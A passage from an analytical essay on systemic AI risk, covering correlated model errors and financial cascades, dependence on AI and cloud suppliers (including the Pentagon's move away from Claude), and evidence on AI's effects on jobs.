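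The same difficulty affects Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But 20 employers with perfect judgement would all reject the same 75%, so the 20% figure measures agreement rather than error. The leaderboard results are better evidence of shared mistakes, though all of those models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

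Shared errors also make AI models less reliable as checks on one another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that a grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A bank that buys a second model to supervise its first therefore does not get a fully independent check.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The two federal market regulators investigated and described a sequence of events that fits Perrow's theory well. A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

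High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This reselling raised the volume, and the program was set to sell more as volume rose. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for instance, the program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if hardly any new buyers had arrived.

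Then the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The program and the fast traders had both followed their instructions. None of this software was AI in today's sense, and economists still disagree about how much blame each participant deserves. A London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day. The crash is still the best real example of automated traders turning a large sale into a collapse, and it happened with software that had very little capability.

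### What financial authorities have seen, simulated and feared

Financial authorities reported no comparable crash caused by language models in their 2026 assessments. In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the financial system, though the risk could grow quickly. As of November, the Bank still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

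Business Quarter reports that in an October survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46% of firms and had broad autonomy at 2%. Broader headlines about adoption can mislead. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial respondents reported using agents, but GMA Network notes that more than half of those were only running pilots.

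The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in 2024 that AI-managed funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. It also found that the AI-managed funds traded more during the turmoil of March 2020. Fast trading is a reason for concern in a crisis, but these findings don't show that the funds moved prices.

Experiments with language models provide mixed evidence on herding, where traders copy one another and ignore their own information. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory studies with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than human traders had, which would make bubbles less likely. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd in situations where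 herding was profitable. The results are evidence against the assumption that AI traders must herd, but the experiment differs greatly from a market in which thousands of agents affect prices.

In *Project Logos*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. They plan to compare the models with simple rule-based traders, find out what makes the models' decisions alike, and see whether the models amplify market stress. The project was still under way in June 2026.

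Most of the recent warnings concern events that have not happened. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, warned the same month that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialize at great speed", GMA Network reports. In August, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, cautioned about frontier AI and about a disorderly fall in markets in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). These dangers are separate, because investors could lose a great deal on overpriced AI companies even if no bank used a language model.

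The authorities are more immediately worried about cyberattacks than about trading. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out three scenarios. In the best, defenders find and fix software flaws faster than attackers exploit them. In the worst, a growing backlog of known flaws lets attackers hit many firms at once. The middle scenario is the most relevant here because the system is still in danger even though large banks defend themselves well. Trouble reaches them through a small supplier, common software or a telecoms network that they all use. The Bank adds that a recent IMF analysis of AI and cyber risk also stressed this route.

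Even in the best scenario, AI finds so many flaws that firms must install fixes much more often, and a bad fix can itself cause an outage. Mozilla repaired 423 flaws in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Suppose one fix in a thousand causes an outage. A firm that installs 10 fixes a month can expect an outage about every eight years, while one that installs 200 a month can expect more than two a year. If several firms install the same bad fix on the same night, their outages will happen at the same time.

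The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that the British financial system remained resilient, but that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections within it. The statement about resilience describes how the system handled the year's actual shocks, while the one about connections concerns a shock that may come later.

### Four tools and what they cost

Testing a model cannot reveal most of this. In the bank example, a tester would report a 1% failure rate whether one bank used the model or all ten did. The danger also depends on who else relies on the model and what they do when it fails, so authorities need tools that work on the whole group of users.

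Stress tests are the most developed of these. A supervisor describes a bad event and asks each firm how it would respond. In the Bank of England's system-wide exercises, firms then learn what the others did and respond again, over several rounds. This can expose plans that work for one firm but fail when every firm tries them, such as selling the same bonds. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for stress tests specific to AI. In her letter, Breeden agreed that they are valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its broader tests. The exercises take a lot of staff time and cover only events that somebody has imagined. A supervisor who always uses the same scenario may also encourage banks to build similar models to pass.

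Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. A five-second pause was enough in 2010, but a badly designed breaker can add to a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Critics argued that investors who saw the first limit approaching rushed to sell before the second one closed the market. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. Breeden has raised the possibility of similar brakes or "kill switches" for faulty AI models. They would need careful planning, because switching off a shared model would take it away from every bank that uses it at the same time.

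Maas recommends diversity, which can be worthwhile even when it leads to more failures overall. In the bank example, suppose five banks keep the model that fails on 1% of days and five move to an unrelated one that fails on 2%. The expected number of failures per day rises from 0.1 to 0.15, but the chance that all ten banks fail together drops from 1% to 0.02%. Diversity may sometimes involve no loss of accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that earlier research found many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Given the results of Kim and colleagues, a buyer has to compare the models' mistakes, because having several suppliers does not guarantee diversity.

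No single bank can know how many others depend on its model, so somebody has to collect that information. Firms could report which model and version they use, for what, and how long they could manage without it. A workshop described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) identified shared technical dependencies as possible common points of failure. Reporting them would mean more paperwork, and an attacker would love to steal the resulting list. But without it, a supervisor cannot tell which column of the bank table describes the real system. The 12 practices for using AI that the Financial Stability Board published in October do not obviously fill the gap. Those that Business Quarter lists, such as management oversight, testing and incident management, are mostly things that a firm does within its own walls. (Rules for critical suppliers are a further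 option.)

### When better models help

A more capable model can make failures rarer, detect attacks sooner and write fixes faster. If nothing else changed, cascades would start less often, but two other things tend to change with capability.

More reliable models may barely reduce simultaneous failures if they also have a larger share of their errors in common. Suppose ten banks each use a separate model, and each model's failure rate falls from 1% of days to 0.1%, while the share of its failures that hit every bank at once rises from 10% to 90%. All ten banks would then fail together on 0.09% of days, compared with 0.1% before, even though each model is ten times as reliable. Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models, but nothing close to the increase in this hypothetical example.

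The other is how people respond to a model's success. The best model attracts the most customers, and when a model rarely fails, managers have a reason to cut the staff and older systems that could take over if it did. The July report warns that risk could also become concentrated if firms come to rely on a handful of frontier AI companies for cyber defence. Attackers benefit from the same progress. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by only four to eight months, so defenders have a short head start.

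More capable AI is most likely to reduce cascading failures where firms use it to add slack. SUERF's *From prompts to payments* describes a simulation in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash and referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. This design is sensible if the bank still employs enough people to respond when agents across the market refer instructions at the same time.

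## Dependence on AI as infrastructure

An AI agent that manages a bank's cash may never make a serious mistake, but the bank still needs it to be available every morning. An organisation has an infrastructural dependence on an AI service when it cannot replace the service quickly or cheaply. The dependence is complete when essential work relies on the service, no substitute is ready, and staff are losing the skill to do without it. A rough way to combine these conditions is to estimate how much work would go undone if the service disappeared:

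Undone work = W × T × (1 − s)

When an AI service becomes unavailable, the backlog depends on how much essential work it handled each day, how many days it takes to get a substitute running, and what share of the work staff can do unaided. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 100 claims a day and a replacement would take 60 days. If staff could manage 70 claims a day, the backlog would reach 1,800. If they had lost practice and could manage only 40, it would reach 3,600. A more accurate model does not reduce either figure, and it may increase the backlog if managers trust it with more work.

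Unlike a cascading failure, dependence on AI can cause harm while every system is working. A supplier can raise its prices, change its terms or retire a model, and a government can ban a model's use. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, although the older model still worked. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, after many users complained.

### Hours without a service

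Most AI services run on large companies' cloud computers, so they can fail when the cloud does. The largest recent outage at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A bug in the software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases triggered it. The database recovered in under three hours, but related faults lasted into the afternoon. The monitoring company Ookla received more than 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had problems.

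*AWS US-EAST-1 Regional Control Plane Outage* (2025), a set of unsigned notes published under Mintlify's name, lists Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority among the organisations affected by a fault in Virginia. According to the notes, many of Amazon's "global" services still relied on control systems in that one region. A customer could therefore pay for computers in Europe and depend on Virginia without knowing it.

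AI services also have outages of their own. Anthropic confirmed a partial outage of several Claude services on 29 September 2026 (Schoon, *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage*, 2026). It lasted from 14:23 to 16:27 UTC, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026). Under a promise of 99.9% availability, a customer who lost access throughout would have used up nearly three months' allowance of downtime, although most offices can wait two hours. NoCrash, which sells monitoring, adds that automated work often stops without warning and that many firms find out when a customer complains.

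### The Pentagon replaces Claude

*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that, until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the US military had authorised for classified work. In January, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the military had used Claude in its raid on Venezuela, a question Anthropic called routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused an instruction during the next operation, and told the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the department had no alternative to Claude.

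The two sides also disagreed over how Claude could be used. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted it for every lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase out existing uses. The same day, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it (Taft, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*). A Pentagon memo in March was narrower. CBS News reports that it gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work, and that the military systems affected included those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

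The memo allowed exemptions for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). This condition, set by the customer itself, is close to a definition of dependence. In September, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

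The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). This was more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). A Korean account of the BBC's reporting, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes the delay to the number of systems that had Claude built into them. The Pentagon is one of the world's richest customers and several leading developers were keen to serve it, yet it needed about seven months to stop using Claude. Palantir's technology chief says the change did not disrupt operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), and Michael says that users of Palantir's Maven system prefer the replacements. Both men have an interest in saying so, and neither has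 published figures.

Two court rulings have left other contractors unsure where they stand, and they now have to plan for losing products that work well. In August, a judge in California found one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk.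 Seventeen former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

No test of Claude's abilities would have revealed the Pentagon's exposure, which came from its having cleared only one model for classified work.

### Computing power across a border

A government can also cut off users abroad. Chinese AI companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China because American rules restrict what they can import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has, since 19 November 2026, required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips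 abroad entirely.

Moonshot would slow down rather than stop, since its researchers would still know how to train models but would not have enough chips of the same quality. The American rule works only because this dependence exists, so Washington can see a means of control in what Beijing sees as a weakness. People who accept the scaling-based conception have a reason to value that control, since it lets a government slow the development of a rival's most capable models.

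| Case | Work that relied on the service | Time to recover or replace it | Evidence of lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon outage, 2025 | Banking, tax, messaging | 14.5 hours | None, and too short to show any |
| Claude outage, 2026 | Different for each customer | 2 hours | None, and too short to show any |
| Pentagon's removal of Claude | Intelligence analysis, among other things | About 7 months | None reported |
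| Loss of overseas chips (possible) | Training new Chinese models | Unknown | Unlikely |

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill through using AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas (growths that can become bowel cancer) in late 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that, in examinations carried out without the tool, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

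A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but lost skill may not explain all of it. In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Randomised trials usually find that such tools raise detection, so the patients or the workload had probably changed as well. The study justifies running a proper trial, but it is too weak to show how fast doctors lose skill.

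Aviation has a longer record of relying on automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' handling of the controls was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognising which instrument had failed. If thinking skills also suffer more than manual ones in other fields, relying on AI is worse for skills than relying on an autopilot, because AI takes over more of the thinking.

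Newcomers may never learn to do the work without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those who had been given the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. One short session is weak evidence about a whole career, but the mechanism could matter a great deal. Suppose an office's experienced staff could do 90% of the work unaided, while recruits who trained with AI could do 30%. If a tenth of the original staff leave each year and recruits replace them, s, the share of work the office could do unaided, falls from 90% to 60% in five years, even if no one loses any skill. An employer that retested only its experienced staff would miss this decline.

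### Governments that rent their AI

Whole countries can depend on foreign AI, and some of the most exposed governments say little about it. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated how strongly each document stressed development and safety. All fourteen strategies received the highest rating for development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's received it for safety, and six were rated low on safety.

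When governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses, and they gave little attention to technological dependency. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that familiar harms have visible victims and fit existing regulation, whereas dependence is diffuse and hard to write policy for. They also warn of "governance dependency", in which countries adopt safety rules and tests that others designed for different conditions. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

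The study does not count mentions of dependence separately, so it cannot show how many governments discuss the subject or what they would do about it. The study also goes too far in concluding that strategies seem to ignore structural risks, since it reports that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms. Statements devoted to AI tend to be optimistic, and the collection leaves out some material for language reasons.

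A government that says nothing about its dependence on foreign AI is not always neglecting the problem. Where a district has no radiologist, the realistic alternative to a foreign AI service may be no service, and there is no existing skill to lose. Renting the service can be the right choice, but a government that does so should still know how long its clinics could manage without it.

### AI as a "regime"

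In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that AI becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, taking part requires access to it, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. Some large arrangements, such as a national computing centre or a platform built on a general-purpose model, then become what he calls "regime-level" infrastructure. In his view, governments should assess these for dependence and lock-in as well as accuracy and safety.

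His framework has four linked parts:

Finance → Infrastructure → Capability → Productivity

Investors fund the data centres that make capable models possible, and the expectation that these models will raise productivity attracts further investment. Whether they will raise it is uncertain, and if results fall well short of expectations for long enough, the investment becomes fragile. Users could therefore lose a service for financial reasons, as well as through outages or political disputes. A company that sells AI below cost in the hope of later profits may have to raise its prices sharply or close after its customers have reorganised their work around its service.

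Herrera describes his claims as conceptual and does not test them on data. He offers seven conditions for recognising regime-level infrastructure, including heavy investment, dependence by other organisations and consequences for society, but sets no threshold and says that no single condition is sufficient. Some conditions would exclude almost nothing. For example, one is that a system needs chips, data centres, energy or networks, and every chatbot meets it. The framework could help a ministry decide what to examine, but a legislator could not yet use it to decide which supplier owes which duty.

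### Supervising suppliers that banks cannot replace

EU financial law already has a trigger based on dependence. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how to exit those that support critical functions. European authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and supervise it directly. They consider how many important firms rely on the supplier and how hard it would be to replace, regardless of how capable its software is.

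The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It included no company that mainly develops AI models, though banks can use many of these companies' models through the listed cloud services. If a critical supplier ignores the supervisors' recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order firms to suspend its services. This penalty is hardest to use against the suppliers that firms most need.

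Britain's regime for critical third parties is similar. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the financial regulators then set standards for them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Both regimes cover only suppliers to the financial sector, so a hospital that depends just as heavily on the same company gets no comparable protection. They are also better suited to technical failures than to political interference, since a supervisor in Frankfurt can make Amazon test its backups but cannot overrule an order from the US government.

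### Keeping a way out

A useful exit plan lists every task that relies on the AI service, names a second supplier already under contract, and includes test cases for checking whether that supplier's model can do those tasks. Staff also have to rehearse the plan. If AI doubles an office's output, working without it for one day in a 20-day month reduces that month's output by 2.5%, a small loss in exchange for being prepared. Doctors should instead practise working without AI on simulators or recorded cases, because switching off a tool that finds more cancers would harm patients.

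Interoperability shortens T, the time it takes to switch. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival, and from January 2027 they may not charge for the switch itself. But with AI, moving data and software connections is easier than adapting the instructions that staff have refined for one model. These may work badly on another model, and staff will have to test them to find out where.

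Competition law can stop a dominant supplier from making it hard for customers to leave or from buying its rivals, but it works slowly. Britain's competition authority opened an investigation into cloud services in October 2023 and finished it in July 2025 by recommending a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft.

Some governments want their own computing power. The EU is planning "AI gigafactories", large public-private centres where European companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run very large models. These centres would protect their users if a foreign cloud company decided to leave. They would still need advanced chips, which are mostly designed in the US and made in Taiwan, but losing access to new chips would become a problem only when the existing machines needed replacing. A government would therefore have years rather than hours to respond, though many of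 the countries in the African study could not afford such a centre.

A cheaper fallback is an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw once a user has downloaded it. According to the Bank of England's evidence, the best of these are only months behind restricted models. The two conceptions conflict most directly here, because people worried about dangerous capabilities want developers to be able to withdraw a model, while people worried about dependence want users to have one that nobody can take away. A government could reconcile the two for most office work, which does not need a frontier model, but not for users who need the strongest model available.

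### Two suppliers or twenty

Concentration has advantages that could be lost in reducing dependence. A regulator can inspect five developers far more closely than fifty. Large suppliers can afford security teams that small ones cannot, and when something breaks, one repair serves every customer. The Amazon outage lasted 0.17% of a year, and many firms would have more downtime than that if they ran their own computers. Adding suppliers to a classified network also means more companies to vet and more ways for a spy to get in.

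This is a strong argument against breaking the market into many small developers, but a customer needs only one good alternative. The Pentagon's new arrangement relies on a handful of leading companies, all large enough to supervise. Different models share many errors, but that matters little here because a second model can still take over when the first becomes unavailable.

Close supervision of AI suppliers cannot prevent every loss of service. A regulator may know everything about a supplier's security and still be unable to stop the supplier from retiring a model or another government from banning it. When users depend on the same few suppliers, one such decision can affect all of them at once. Regulators can supervise those suppliers and also require essential users to keep a tested alternative, but that alternative is hardest to maintain where supervision has worked well, because users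 of a service that rarely fails have little reason to practise switching.

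## Labour effects as a risk to be governed

An AI service that never fails can still harm the people whose work it takes over. Suppose a call centre installs an AI agent that answers every question correctly, leaks no data and follows its instructions, and the company then dismisses a third of its staff. A safety tester would find nothing wrong with the agent, and nobody would file an incident report. Improving the agent could allow the company to dismiss more people.

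Engineers who work on AI safety mostly try to make a system do what its owner wants, or to stop outsiders from misusing it. Neither approach helps prevent job losses, because the owner wants the savings from cutting those jobs.

### Harm, risk or ordinary economic change

Economies lose and create jobs all the time, and few people would say that automatic telephone exchanges were a safety failure because they put operators out of work. Whether a labour effect counts as a harm depends partly on whose losses one considers. Suppose AI saves a company and its customers $10 million a year, while 100 dismissed workers each lose $40,000 a year in pay. An economist adding these up would find a net gain of $6 million a year, but the workers together lose $4 million a year, and the winners have no duty to compensate them.

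The same event can therefore be an ordinary change for the economy and a serious harm to some of the people in it. Before it happens, it is a risk to everyone in similar work. The harm to a clerk who loses a job is small if they find an equally good one within a month, but severe if they never earn as much again. A government can reduce what disaster planners call vulnerability through benefits or training, without trying to stop the change itself. The harm also depends on scale, because a labour market that can absorb a few thousand clerks may not absorb a million at once. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues counted inequality and unemployment among the possible causes of a catastrophe.

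More productive workers do not always mean fewer jobs. If AI multiplies each worker's output by A, and the price of the service falls in proportion, employment changes by this factor:

Jobs after / jobs before = A^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Testing the AI model cannot determine ε. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites research in which AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, so A would be 1.15. Employers would then need about 7% fewer workers if ε is 0.5, the same number if it is 1, and 15% more if it is 2.

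### Capability or adoption

The leaders of AI laboratories tend to forecast job losses from what models can do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, cite a 2025 prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said customer support would be "totally gone". The reasoning is that once a model does a task more cheaply than a person, employers who keep paying people will lose business to those who do not. If so, job losses follow from gains in capability, and capability tests give some warning of them.

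The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of useful products, the decision to adopt a product, and its spread through society. Different factors limit the speed of each step. Testing takes time where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so a model cannot learn it from text.

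Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electrification did little to raise factory productivity. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to take decades as well, even if progress in AI methods speeds up greatly, and they expect people to move to tasks not yet automated.

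Some of their evidence is out of date. They described AI's impact on real software engineering as apparently modest, but recent models have about a 50% chance of completing a programming task that takes a person a week. Their distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still matters. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard found that in the Danish workplaces that did most to promote chatbots, 93% of workers had used one at work by late 2024, but 28% used one daily.

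The slow-diffusion argument is about when work changes, but who loses also depends on how employers redesign jobs and how much power workers have to object. If AI lets each member of a support team handle 15% more calls, the manager can dismiss 13% of the team, cut a 40-hour week to about 35 hours, or keep everybody and answer more calls. Hollywood's screenwriters, who have a strong union, won a contract in 2023 under which studios cannot require them to use AI, but most call-centre workers have no similar protection.

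| | Displacement follows capability | Displacement follows adoption, work design and bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Where jobs go | Occupations whose tasks models do well, in most firms and countries at about the same time | Workplaces that use AI to replace staff, while similar workplaces keep theirs |
| How fast | Within a few years of models being able to do the work | Over decades in the whole economy, sooner in a few occupations |
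| What would count against it | Exposed occupations keep growing for years after models can do most of their tasks | Exposed occupations shrink everywhere soon after each advance, whatever employers and unions do |

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most striking evidence of displacement comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in their data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall against their less exposed peers is:

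1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

A year earlier, the gap for young workers was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed. The gap shrank to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It shrank to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Perhaps something else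 hurt graduate jobs, or perhaps AI mainly affects the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of AI's real effect. More and less exposed occupations had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

Danish data, unlike the American payrolls, make it possible to compare chatbot users with similar non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records and compared the two groups before and after ChatGPT's launch. By December 2024, any average effect on pay or hours was smaller than 2%. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

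Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. If AI caused the fall, it did not do so through each workplace's own adoption, which is how the socio-technical account would expect it to happen. Otherwise, the American gap may also have another explanation, and the capability account loses its best evidence.

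The Danish result has limits. The records stop before many of the most capable models existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that anticipation and wider market effects can mislead anyone who compares firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. A firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, and a firm that adopts AI may take customers from one that does not, so that the jobs disappear at the second firm.

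### Why other studies find so little

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, studies the whole American labour market. Its first report examined whether the mix of occupations had shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found broad stability, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 2026 update again found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

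This and the payroll result can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A gap of 21 percentage points among this group comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21). A change this small is easy to miss in national totals, but it matters a great deal to people looking for their first job.

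Studies of new graduates disagree in a similar way. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, rated college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually take. According to the US Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because some went into lower-paying sectors. By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees.

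The two studies measure different things. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so the unemployment rate does not show what she has lost. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, which could make a fall in the most exposed majors hard to detect.

AI may also affect pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations for the investment firm Apollo and found slower real wage growth where AI use was high, but no detectable effect on employment. The slowdown was steepest among low earners and absent among top earners, as one would expect if bargaining power determines whose wages suffer. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll records can separate young workers from experienced ones in the same occupation, found nearly the opposite, with employers adjusting hiring rather than base pay.

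### Call centres

Customer support should be an early test of the capability account, because chatbots have long been able to do some of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts the industry's worldwide headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show headcount lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, other office work has continued to grow.

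The Straits Times reports, however, that the industry's contact-centre and business-process segment in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. A worldwide fall is compatible with growth in one country, especially if companies in rich countries are moving the remaining work to cheaper places. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Apollo's chief economist argues AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. But hiring in the Philippines might have been stronger without AI, and proposed American limits on offshoring could slow it for reasons unrelated to automation.

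A 5.3% fall in under three years is far from "totally gone", though the latest quarterly drop was the steepest yet. Where workers go next matters more to them than the average fall. Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, only 10.8% of those who move reach better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half move to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

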